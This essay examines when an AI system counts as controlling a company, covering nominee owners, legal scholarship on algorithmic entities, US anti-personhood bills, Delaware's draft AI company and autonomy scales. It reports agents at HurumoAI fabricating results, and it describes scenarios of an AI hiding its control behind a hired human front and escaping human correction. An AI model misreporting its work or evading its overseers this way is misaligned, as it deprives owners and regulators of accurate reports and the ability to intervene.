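# When does an asset or company count as controlled by an AI system?

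## Why is it not enough to ask who owns the company?

In the plainest sense, an AI system controls a company when the system, rather than any person, decides what the company does. It controls an asset when it decides what happens to that asset. People disagree about how much decision-making a person must give up before either is true, and the dispute matters to any lawmaker who wants to keep AI systems from holding wealth. Software cannot own anything in its own name. Law professor Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) explains that American law treats a program as property, which cannot itself hold property or bind anyone to a contract. The company register therefore lists a human or another company as the owner, and it is poor evidence of who makes the decisions.

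### Title, control and the people behind a company

A company is a legal person, meaning it can own property, make contracts and sue. When a baker turns her business into a limited company, the company owns the ovens and owes the miller for the flour, and the baker owns the company. Title is formal legal ownership, as recorded in a register or deed. A daughter has title to a flat if she is the registered owner, even if her father paid for it. Control is the power to decide what happens to an asset or what a company does, whoever holds title. If the father picks the tenants, sets the rent and decides when to sell, he controls the flat.

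Legal ownership and control of a company are very often separate, mostly for innocent reasons. Andres Knobel points out in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that a 0.01 per cent stake in a listed company may be worth millions of dollars and still give its holder no control. A shareholder with a majority of the votes, however, has full control.

Some people deliberately separate ownership from control by using a nominee, who holds title or office on behalf of another party and follows that party's wishes. A man who lets his brother-in-law list him as a company director, and who signs whatever he is sent, is a nominee. Other nominees do this for a living. LoPucki cites contracts under which a nominee director acts only on the client's written instructions. He also cites two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies in the records of four tax havens.

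Investigators look past the nominee to find the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or asset. Knobel's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), published in the financial crime magazine ACAMS Today, explains the idea with a shoe business. If the shoe seller holds the shares in his own company, the register shows who he is. If a second company holds the shares, the register shows only that company, and the beneficial owner is the human behind it. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires the beneficial owner to be a human. Its definition assumes that every ownership chain, however long, ends with one. LoPucki noticed that the drafters had not considered a chain that ends in software.

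That possibility depends on AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, paying or contracting, without a human approving each step. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) similarly defines them as systems that plan and act towards goals "with little or no human oversight". *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an agent named Luna already decides on stock and prices and hires the staff at Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026 as an experiment. *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy an existing company and give an AI real authority over it, with the task of doubling its revenue.

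Agents do not always do this work well. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a company where the journalist Evan Ratliff gave agents most of the senior posts. One agent reported a 40 per cent gain in mobile performance when nobody had done any development work. Ratliff estimated that the agents made up a tenth of what they told him, and by May 2026 the company had made no money. An experimental shop and a start-up with no revenue do little to show that an AI can keep a business profitable for years, but they are decent evidence that people will let agents make day-to-day decisions anyway.

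### The route that a ban on title leaves open

Suppose a legislature forbids AI systems to hold title to property, as some American lawmakers have proposed. A woman registers a company, takes all the shares and opens a bank account. She gives an AI agent the passwords and signs whatever the bank or the tax office needs a person to sign. The agent decides what to buy, what to sell and where to reinvest, but it never owns a share or a dollar, so nobody has broken the ban. The register would look the same whether she is a human front, meaning a nominee whose decisions an AI system in fact makes, or an owner who has bought good software.

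In May 2025 the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that works on tax abuse and financial secrecy, set out four situations in which people might use AI to set up or control companies:

- A person uses AI to invent a false identity, with forged documents to match, and registers a company under it. The person still controls the company, and the group sees little difference from the use of an ordinary nominee.
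- A person has AI automate the forming of companies, down to their names and countries of registration. This resembles the existing trade in shelf companies, which dealers form in advance and sell later. A human remains in control.
- A person sets up a company but allows only an AI to control it. Here control is in doubt.
- An AI both registers and controls the company. Someone asks an open-source model to make money, say, and the model settles on founding companies as the means. Here too control is in doubt, and the person who typed the request may own no part of the result.

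In an ACAMS Today article, Knobel speculates that an AI agent told to design the most appealing shoe might start selling shoes to find out whether people like them, and might itself hire a nominee to register the company in person. The scenario is speculative, but no step in it requires the AI to hold title.

Even without AI, a company can have no visible human owner. The Tax Justice Network gives the example of John, who sets up Company A, has it set up and own Company B, and then transfers his shares in A to B. The two companies now own each other, and no human appears in the chain. An investigator can still find John by asking who runs the companies instead of who owns them, because he manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the key decisions. If an AI agent did all this in John's place, the investigator would find no human.

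The group does not claim that all automation has this effect. A smart contract, a program that carries out fixed instructions by itself, might buy gold below one price and sell it above another. The person who set those prices still controls the company, much as the founder of a trust can govern it through the instructions he leaves. But the group argues that even the developers of generative AI cannot predict or control how it makes decisions, so a founder who merely paid for the service has no actual influence over those decisions.

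That last step needs more support. An owner cannot predict everything a human manager will do either, and few would say that an owner who can sack the manager tomorrow has lost control of the firm. The analysis leaves open whether the founder could dismiss the AI and take the assets back. It also barely addresses who keeps the profit until it proposes a remedy, which is to count anyone who benefits financially as a beneficial owner. Both facts would change most people's view of the founder.

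### Where the question came from

Lawyers were arguing about this well before AI agents could run a shop. Shawn Bayern (2016), also an American law professor, argued that statutes on the limited liability company, a flexible American business form, appear to permit "memberless" companies, which act according to an agreement or an algorithm with no human member in charge. One way to create one is John's circle, in which a founder makes two companies the only members of each other and then withdraws from both. Bayern saw few drawbacks and favoured experimenting with such companies.

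LoPucki saw algorithmic entities, which are companies or other legal entities with no human controllers, as a threat to humanity. On his definition, an algorithm controls an entity only if it makes the entity's decisions without human participation and any human who created it has lost the ability to modify it. He argued that a program without a company can extort ransoms and wreck networks, but cannot lease a building, open a bank account or sue a debtor, because it lacks a legal identity. It could fake a human identity, but that is a crime and the fake could always be discovered. A company gives it a lawful identity in as little as an hour, in a form that business people already trust, and it can hire different people to appear in person when needed. The company would also hide the algorithm's control, because most governments in 2018, and American states above all, did not know who controlled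 the companies they chartered and so could not tell which ones had no human in charge. LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where it helps to have nobody the police can arrest. He also expected reform to fail, because governments compete to sell company charters and buyers prefer governments that ask the fewest questions.

Bayern objected that an AI gains little from having its own company, since it can already do nearly as much "with a single willing collaborator", meaning a human front. LoPucki replied that companies without human controllers are worse in three respects. They would be more ruthless, because there are things almost any human would refuse to do. They would be harder to deter, because a human controller can go to prison and has friends and relatives to face. And they would be easier to copy, since each new company would otherwise need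 another suitable person.

The reply is a good one against a collaborator who can still say no. It is much weaker against one who has sold the right to say no, because such a person contributes a signature and no restraint. LoPucki half concedes this later in the article. An AI that holds a company's voting shares through another entity, he writes, could elect human directors, tell them what to do and replace those who refuse. He counts the company as algorithmic all the same, on the ground that the directors have neither the right nor the ability to control the algorithm. So the presence of a human does not settle the matter even for him. (His forecast about crime is conjecture, and his account of American disclosure rules describes the law of 2018, but neither weakness touches this point.)

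The front is also a greater practical concern than the empty company, because a compliant human becomes more useful when it is hard to form a company with no humans in it. LoPucki checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including Germany, India and China. All eight required a company to have members or shareholders from the start, and five required owners that were themselves companies to name a natural person to act for them. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) defends his reading of the American statutes against critics who think courts would find some way to block it. If the critics are right, an AI would need a human name in the United States too. Delaware may soon offer an open alternative to a front. A draft law due to go before its legislature in January 2027 would create a company in which a member holds the equity and an AI agent manages, according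 to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026).

### The test firm

To make proposed definitions easier to judge, this section uses one example, an invented company that buys goods wholesale and resells them. It has one human shareholder, and the register shows her as the owner. The five versions below differ only in how she and the AI divide the work, the money and the power to end the arrangement.

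| Version | What the AI does | What the owner does | Where the profit goes | Can the owner dismiss the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Drafts orders, prices and contracts | Decides | To the owner | Yes |
| B | Recommends each move | Sometimes refuses | To the owner | Yes |
| C | Acts alone within limits | Sets the limits | To the owner | Yes |
| D | Proposes every move | Approves everything unread | To the owner | Yes |
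| E | Makes every decision | Signs, for a fixed fee | Where the AI directs | She has agreed not to intervene |

The five versions would look the same in the register. The firm's internal records would be of limited help, because B and D could both show the AI making a proposal and the owner approving it. Products that work this way are on sale. Under30CEO's *AI Agents for Business*, which is an enthusiastic write-up and not an independent test, describes Velo Prime, a service that proposes its next business move to the owner and waits for approval before acting. The same software could produce version B or version D, with nearly identical logs, depending on whether the owner reads the proposals or just clicks through them. Version C, in which nobody approves individual deals, would look the most automated in the records, although its owner has made real choices about what the AI may do.

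D is the difficult case. Its owner is not a nominee, because she holds the shares for herself and keeps the profit, but none of the firm's decisions start with her. The Tax Justice Network would probably count D, and perhaps C, as a company that a human registers and an AI controls. LoPucki's definition covers neither, because both owners can end the AI's role.

Even E is not certain. If a court would let the owner break her promise, she still has a right to control the company and is just not using it. LoPucki found the same difficulty with nominee shareholders in public companies, who must disclose their voting power. The disclosure is false unless they really have that power, and if they have it, they can shut the algorithm out.

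A definition can misclassify this firm by missing E or by including A or B. A rule that counts the firm as human-controlled if it has a human shareholder, or a human signature on each contract, misses E, and anyone can satisfy it by paying the owner's fee. Knobel's proposal in ACAMS Today to require at least one human in every company, with an in-person identity check, would not detect E either, because its owner can turn up with her passport. It would at least provide someone to hold liable, which is his main purpose. A rule based on whether an AI's output led to the company's decisions includes both A and B, because the owner in A works from the AI's drafts and the owner in B mostly takes its advice. It would also include the business of a shopkeeper who lets software suggest her weekly order.

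## What do the laws and bills written so far say?

American lawmakers have dealt with AI ownership mainly by denying AI systems the legal personhood that companies have. Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Tennessee followed in April 2026. Bills in Ohio and Missouri would also bar AI systems from managing companies. A draft law in Delaware would instead create a kind of company for AI agents to manage. None of these bills defines what it means for an AI to control something. The Delaware draft comes closest to a definition, but it would cover only companies that opt in.

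### The four bans on personhood

Idaho's ban, as reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". A second sentence protects the status of corporations and other business entities that Idaho law already recognised. The ban is among the rules on who can be a party to a lawsuit. It stops an AI from suing in its own name, but it does not affect a company that an AI directs, because the company is already a legal person. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the Utah and North Dakota laws as measures that stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

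Tennessee changed a definition instead. According to FastDemocracy's *Statutes and Codification*, its act excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The sponsors had AI executives in mind, and their announcement, Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), cited companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. The definition does not mention company office, but it could bar an AI from a post that another Tennessee statute reserves for a person. That would not affect the test firm, where a person fills every post, even in version E.

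All four laws mostly confirm existing law, since software already could not hold property. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts related bills in twelve states since 2022, many with nearly identical wording. The main motives it lists are religious belief, human responsibility for harm, and child safety. Preventing AI systems from accumulating wealth is not among them, which may explain why the texts do so little about it. Oklahoma nearly became the fifth state with a ban. Its House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the state had adopted almost no AI regulation.

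### What Ohio and Missouri would forbid

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in September 2025, is mainly about blame. Its sponsor wants to rule out "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Two of its provisions bear on control. One bars AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of a legal entity, or in any similar role, and voids any such appointment. The other provides that the law will not recognise AI systems as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including bank accounts and digital assets. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1462* (2025) and its successor for the 2026 session, *House Bill No. 1769*, contain both provisions in almost the same words.

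None of the three bills defines "controlling". Missouri's official summaries, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1462* and *HB 1769*, make this harder to notice by stating that an AI cannot be an "owner, controller, or holder of title", as if a controller were a recognised legal position like an owner. The bills themselves never use the word "controller". In the Ohio legislature's own guide to its bill, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, Strohacker (2025) uses a similar phrase without explaining it, though he does point out that the bill defines "emergent properties" and then never uses the term.

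The bills define the owner of an AI system as anyone that "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" it. Here, "controls" refers to human control of software, so the definition would not help a court decide whether software controlled a company.

The property clause may not forbid AI control. On the most natural reading, it bars courts and agencies from treating an AI as a legal holder of property. Someone who lets an AI trade from his brokerage account would then break no rule, because the law would still treat the account as his, and none of the three bills penalizes letting an AI manage assets. Another possible reading is that the clause bans AI systems from having power over property in practice. A court would then have to decide how much power is too much, with no definition to work from.

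Another clause attributes assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with" AI to whoever is responsible for the AI's development, deployment or operation. Different parties are often responsible for each. In the test firm, a laboratory may have developed the underlying model, a software company may have turned it into a purchasing service, and the owner operates it. Read literally, the clause gives all three a claim to the stock in her warehouse. Ohio's bill refers to "the person responsible" in the singular, and Missouri's bills give no order of priority.

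The clause is best read as assigning the assets to the business that uses the AI. That business usually holds title to them already, so the clause usually changes nothing. It would also change nothing for a company with no humans in it, because both states accept an organisation as the responsible party. The clause would, however, stop anyone from claiming that an AI's earnings belong to the AI and so keeping them from people it had harmed, which is close to what the Ohio sponsor wanted.

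The ban on AI officers and managers would have more effect, at least on businesses that are open about what they do. Luna, the agent that hires the staff at Andon Market, looks a lot like a manager. If the bill passed and an Ohio shop appointed such an agent, the appointment would be void. The bill does not cover what would happen to the jobs of people the agent had already hired.

The shop could also keep the agent and stop calling it a manager. The bill forbids an AI to be appointed manager or to "serve as" one, and a court might apply "serve as" to an AI that does a manager's work without the title. But the only stated remedy is to void the appointment, and the shop may never have made one.

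### A test of who has the last word

The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, which a committee approved in February 2026, contains the same ban on AI officers and managers. It comes closer to covering who actually makes decisions, because it would also forbid companies to authorise an AI to exercise "final decision-making authority over matters requiring fiduciary judgment", the kind of judgment that a director or trustee owes to the people whose interests she serves. The bill's examples include corporate governance, financial reporting and the approval of material transactions, meaning those large enough to matter to the business.

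Under this wording, a company could break the law even if its AI held no title, which is an improvement on the House bills. But the word "final" is a weakness, because an owner who approves every proposal unread still has the final say. The text is also vague about remedies, since the sentence that voids appointments does not mention decisions an AI made without proper authority. Business groups had wider complaints. NetChoice's *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026) called the bill's liability regime "untenable".

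None of the Ohio and Missouri bills has become law:

- **Ohio HB 469** had three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. The legislature's page, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, listed no vote as of July 2026.
- **Missouri HB 1462** died in May 2025, according to BillTrack50.
- **Missouri HB 1769** won a committee vote of 10 to 0 after the committee merged it with a similar bill. The official summary, the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, lists a new definition of "deployer" but still none of control. The tracking site UnGovr records that the merged bill died when the session ended in May 2026, and blames pressure from the Trump administration on states to defer to federal policy.
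- **Missouri SB 1012** passed the Senate on 6 May 2026 in a later version. Six days afterwards a House committee voted against it, as FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence* records.

### How Delaware would describe an AI-run company

The Delaware draft rests on the view that AI systems will run companies regardless of the law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would probably fail, and that a recognised legal form makes an AI system "legible to law". Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the state's partnership with industry on the project, so he has a commercial interest in its success.

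The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, defined only as a company formed under the act. Only applicants to a regulatory sandbox could form one. A sandbox is a temporary scheme in which officials exempt selected firms from certain rules and monitor the results. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC's manager is the AI agent that its member has designated. The draft counts this agent as a "person" for the purposes of management, whereas Tennessee has just excluded all software from that term.

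Each AIC must have exactly one member, which supplies the capital and may receive the profits. The member can be a human or an ordinary Delaware company, but not another AIC. In practice it would have to be a company or other organisation, because the sandbox does not admit individuals, so the owner of the test firm would need to apply through a company. The draft also provides for a named individual to represent the member. The AIC must give that person's contact details to its registered agent, the local firm that receives its legal papers. This gives a claimant someone to write to, but does not show that a human makes the member's decisions, since the representative could be a nominee and an AI agent could be directing the member as well as the AIC.

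The draft partly protects the power of recall, meaning a human's practical ability to dismiss the AI and take back the assets. The member can dissolve the company whenever it chooses and keep whatever is left after the debts are paid. Applicants must also swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent when the test ends or if officials stop the test early. But the member's right to dissolve the company is not on the draft's list of rules that the operating agreement, the company's internal contract with the member, cannot change. A member could apparently sign the right away, much as the owner in version E has agreed not to intervene.

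The draft also addresses a problem that the bans do not. Many legal wrongs depend on what somebody knew or intended, and a company that no human runs may have no human whose knowledge matters. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and its company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its own acts, any act it directed another person to take, and the consequences that a prudent human would have foreseen. For example, if an agent received a report that the paint on a toy was toxic and kept selling the toy, the company would have trouble arguing that nobody knew about the paint.

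Fasken considers it uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice. The presumption about knowledge could cover a great deal, because a model trained on a large body of text can derive many facts that no human manager would have in mind. Of all the provisions in these texts, the presumption about directing other people comes closest to describing a human front. Under it, a court would start by assuming that the agent intended the signature it told the human front to give. But the presumption applies only inside an AIC, and people who use a human front to hide an AI's role are unlikely to form one.

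### Status by declaration and status by fact

A law can define an AI-run company in two ways. Under status by declaration, a company is AI-run because it registered as such. Under status by fact, it is AI-run because a court has looked at who makes the decisions and found that an AI does. A city faces the same choice when it defines a taxi. It can count any car with a taxi licence, which is easy to check but misses unlicensed drivers. Or it can count any car whose driver carries strangers for money, which can catch unlicensed drivers, but then someone has to watch the car and decide whether a friend who pays for petrol is a paying passenger.

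Delaware's draft relies on companies to declare that an AI agent runs them. An Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) must have that term or an abbreviation of it in its name, and the document that creates it must state that an AI agent manages its affairs and conducts its business. Argentina's company-law reform provides for companies run by algorithms or AI agents and requires them to have the word "Automated" in their names.

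These labels let a supplier see what he is dealing with and let a regulator study the companies on the list. The Delaware draft discourages false declarations by requiring the founding document to be signed under penalty of perjury, so a human who secretly ran an AIC herself would be taking a serious risk. But the draft doesn't require ordinary companies to disclose an AI's role. If the owner in version E registers an ordinary company and never mentions the AI, she has made no false statement under this act.

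She also has little reason to volunteer. An AIC pays a tax of $1,000 a year, must hold a minimum amount of capital, and has to tell every trading partner that it is part of a test. Its member must open the relevant records to officials. In return, the member gets exemptions from some rules and protection from the company's debts, though an ordinary limited liability company already protects its owners from debts. The AIC does add some protection, because its member would not be liable for the company's acts merely because the company was acting as its agent, as long as the company had enough capital. That could appeal to an established business that is worried about lawsuits. It is much less useful to people who want to hide the AI's role, who are the main concern for a law against AI wealth.

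Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez respond that if AI commerce has no lawful place to operate, it will move offshore and onto anonymous systems. They may be right about some cautious businesses, but a person who would go offshore to avoid attention is unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the state's Attorney General.

Compulsory registration would not solve the problem either. Officials would still have to decide which unregistered companies should have registered, and they could do that only by looking at who makes each company's decisions. So a registration requirement needs a factual test of who controls a company, and the Delaware draft does not include one.

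The Ohio and Missouri House bills combine the two approaches. An appointment is a kind of declaration, because the company has to give the AI a role. The clause on assets applies whatever the company declares, but it requires only that the assets have some association with AI. Of all these texts, the committee version of Missouri's SB 1012 comes closest to a factual test of control, but it still depends on an authorisation.

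### The test firm under these texts

The wordings give different results for three versions of the test firm: version C, where the AI acts alone within limits; version D, where the owner approves everything without reading it; and version E, where she is paid not to intervene. The last column of the table treats Delaware's definition of an AI agent as a test of fact, though the draft does not use it that way.

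| Version | Does the AI "serve as" a manager? (Missouri HB 1769) | Does the AI have final authority? (Missouri SB 1012, committee text) | Is the firm an AIC? (Delaware) | Does the software match Delaware's definition of an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Arguable | Yes, for any large deal it can make alone | Only if it registers | Yes |
| D | Probably not | No | Only if it registers | Unclear |
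| E | Probably | Yes, if the agreement comes to light | Only if it registers | Probably |

The owner in C has thought about what the AI may buy and how much it may spend, and she can dismiss it. She is still at risk under SB 1012 because the AI can place a large order without asking her, which gives it final authority over a material transaction. The owner in D pays no attention to her business but is at less risk, because nothing happens until she clicks. The easiest way for the owner in C to comply would be to add an approval button and press it without looking. Her firm would then be the same as D, with less human judgment than before, even though the rule is meant to keep humans in charge.

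HB 1769 has another provision that might reach the owner in D. People who operate an AI system must maintain "proper oversight" of it if it could affect human welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so may count as negligence. Approving proposals without reading them is a good example of poor oversight. But a negligence claim normally needs somebody who has suffered harm, so if the firm trades profitably and hurts nobody, no one has a reason to sue. Even a successful claim would only make the owner pay for the damage, and the AI could go on making the decisions.

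In version E, a court applying HB 1769 could conclude that the AI serves as the firm's manager and treat the agreement behind the arrangement as void. The owner would then be free to intervene, but nobody could make her, and her fee would still give her a reason not to. If she changed her mind, the clause on assets would help her because it confirms that the firm's money cannot belong to the AI. SB 1012 would cover the arrangement more directly, since the owner's promise gives the AI the final say, but enforcing it would depend on somebody finding that promise. If the two sides had an unwritten understanding, the firm's records could look exactly like those of version D.

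Delaware's definition has trouble with both D and E. It depends on "routine human supervision or intervention", but the draft doesn't explain any of those words. An owner who clicks on every proposal or signs every contract does so routinely. Her software is not an AI agent if a click or a signature counts as intervention, but it is one if supervision means considering what the software proposes, because she never does. The draft can leave this unresolved for companies that have registered and named their agent, but a legislature that borrowed the definition for a ban on AI wealth would have to decide whether a click or a signature is enough.

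## At what point does delegating to an AI become being directed by it?

Engineers faced a version of Delaware's problem in the 1970s, when they had to decide how much of a job to hand over to a computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and graded automation on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the human does the whole job. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then narrows them down and picks one, but the human can ignore it. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts alone, and it always reports back at level 7, reports when asked at level 8, and reports when it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

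The scale gives odd results for the test firm. Version D, where the owner approves everything unread, is at level 5 because nothing happens until she clicks. Version E is also at level 5 because the AI needs her signature. Version C, where the AI acts alone within the owner's limits, is at level 7 or above, so the most attentive of these three owners has the most automated firm. That ranking makes sense for a robot arm on the seabed, where there is no doubt about who owns the arm or who keeps what it picks up. It is much less useful for a business, where both may be in dispute.

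Engineers also noticed early on that a person can be in charge of a machine but have almost no part in what it does. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", which fairly describes the owner in D.

### Five roles for the user

Many scales have followed, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several. Some grade the software, for instance by whether it can do one automated task or a range of them. Others grade the relationship between the software and its user. A law about control needs the second kind, since B and D can run on the same software.

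The best developed of these is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted these levels to sort companies' own agents by risk.

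| Level | User's role | What the user does | Versions of the test firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | A |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over any task | None |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | B |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off on important actions | C, D and E |
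| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch | None |

Some of these placements are debatable. B is at level 3 only if the owner gives reasons when she refuses a proposal, so that the AI can adjust. If she just says yes or no, she is an approver too. C fits level 4 well, since Feng and his co-authors describe an approver who can specify in advance which actions need her consent. Their agent shows her its plan without asking for comments, and otherwise consults her only when it gets stuck or needs her to confirm a choice.

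D and E are the hardest cases to separate, because in both the software prepares a deal and waits for a human to sign. Neither owner ever intervenes, so if that is a reason to move E up to level 5, it is also a reason to move D, and the two still share a level. E arguably doesn't fit anywhere on the scale, since even an observer has an off-switch and E's owner has promised not to use hers.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels can merge. They write that if a user can let a level 4 agent earn revenue "with a simple approval", its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that earns the revenue alone. They also ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", but leave the question open.

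The paper's proposed test of autonomy would not distinguish D from E either. An examiner first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help. If it fails, the examiner adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds often enough. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. This is a sensible way to examine software, but B, D and E could all use identical software, and all three firms would then get the same grade. The paper also suggests that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A level 4 certificate would be accurate both for the owner who keeps her profits and for the woman who signs for a fee.

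The framework does not record who receives the profit or whether the user is free to leave, because it is meant to help developers design products and they rarely need to know either.

### Why a sensible owner might approve everything

The owner in D has stopped making decisions, but that doesn't make her negligent, and a definition shouldn't count her firm as AI-controlled for that reason. Economists have a good explanation of why.

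Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. People often have formal authority without real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have limited control over their boards, and that top executives often rubber-stamp a division's projects, approving them without considering the merits. A country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

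Their model has a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. Together they can carry out one project or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and some would do serious damage. Each party can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and that effort reveals either everything or nothing. An informed principal picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. An uninformed principal would be unwise to pick for herself, because she might choose a damaging project, so she can accept the agent's proposal or do nothing.

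Now let the principal be the owner of the test firm and the agent be her AI. Suppose that she is informed about any given deal with probability P, and that the AI is informed with probability q, independently of her. If an uninformed owner accepts what the AI proposes, the AI's proposal settles the matter whenever the AI is informed and she is not. The probability of that is:

(1 − P)q

If an owner has studied one deal in twenty (P = 0.05) and the AI nearly always has the facts (q = 0.95), the AI's proposal settles 0.95 × 0.95 of the deals, or about 90 per cent. The owner settles 5 per cent. In the remaining 5 per cent or so, neither knows enough and the firm does nothing. If she studies half the deals instead (P = 0.5), the AI's share falls to 47.5 per cent and hers rises to 50. She would have to study almost half of the firm's deals to settle more of them than this AI does.

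Accepting a proposal unread is rational only if the principal assumes that what suits the agent also does her some good. Aghion and Tirole suppose that if the principal's favourite project would earn her B, the agent's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is greater than zero and at most one. If the best available deal would make the firm $1,000 and α is 0.6, an owner who accepts an informed proposal unread can expect $600. If she refuses it, she gets nothing.

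The same model shows why a better AI can make its owner less attentive. If she studies a deal, she gets B. If she doesn't, she gets αB whenever the AI is informed, or qαB on average. Studying the deal is therefore worth B(1 − qα) to her, before accounting for her time. With the figures above, that is $430. If the AI's interests match hers more closely, and α rises to 0.95, the value of studying drops to about $98. If studying a deal takes her a whole day, $98 isn't enough to justify it.

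An honest and sensible owner may therefore have almost no real authority over her own firm. She is likely to have even less if the AI proposes deals faster than she can read them, because in the model, overload and urgency also give subordinates more real authority. A definition based only on real authority would count her firm as controlled by the AI because she chose good software.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the principal knows α, the degree to which the agent's interests match her own. The owner of the test firm can only estimate α from results, and if she is badly wrong she may go on approving deals that hurt her. Still, α shows a difference between D and E that the two scales don't capture. The owner in D approves everything because she expects to gain from it, so she would have a reason to start reading what she approves if the profits stopped. The owner in E receives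 a fixed fee however good or bad the deals are, and she will keep signing while the firm loses money, as long as somebody pays her.

### How people supervise agents in practice

There is some evidence, mostly from programmers, on how much authority people keep. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents built on Claude, the company's family of AI models. Some came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and others from the service that outside businesses use to access its models.

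When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.

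Anthropic reads this as a change in the method of supervision. Newcomers check every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it goes wrong. If that is right, a legal test based on approvals would rank the two groups in the wrong order, much as the undersea scale does with versions C and D.

The reading is plausible, though an interruption is not always a sign of judgment. In 17 per cent of the cases Anthropic sampled, people stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

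Among the outside businesses, Anthropic sampled 998,481 single actions, such as running code or sending a message. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for the most complex. These figures need some caution because Claude did the classifying, the data cover one company's customers, and nearly half of the actions were software engineering. Business owners might watch more closely than programmers do, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit but a wholesaler may be unable to send back 4,000 kettles.

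People also treat large decisions differently from small ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex, though it has a product to promote, since the article argues for replacing these approvals with automatic checks. Most of the requests are probably routine and safe, so users who read them would probably approve most of them too. The difference between the two rates suggests that the test firm's owner could approve nearly every order and still have a real say over what the business sells.

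Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in a mode where a second program checks each action so the user doesn't have to. This complicates any definition of control that relies on approval, because a business run this way could have a record of a check on every transaction even though no person did any of the checking.

### Shops that an AI has run

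Programmers delegate tasks to AI, but a few experiments have delegated a whole business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shelves stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, and it lost money. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which began "You are the owner of a vending machine", although Claudius owned nothing.

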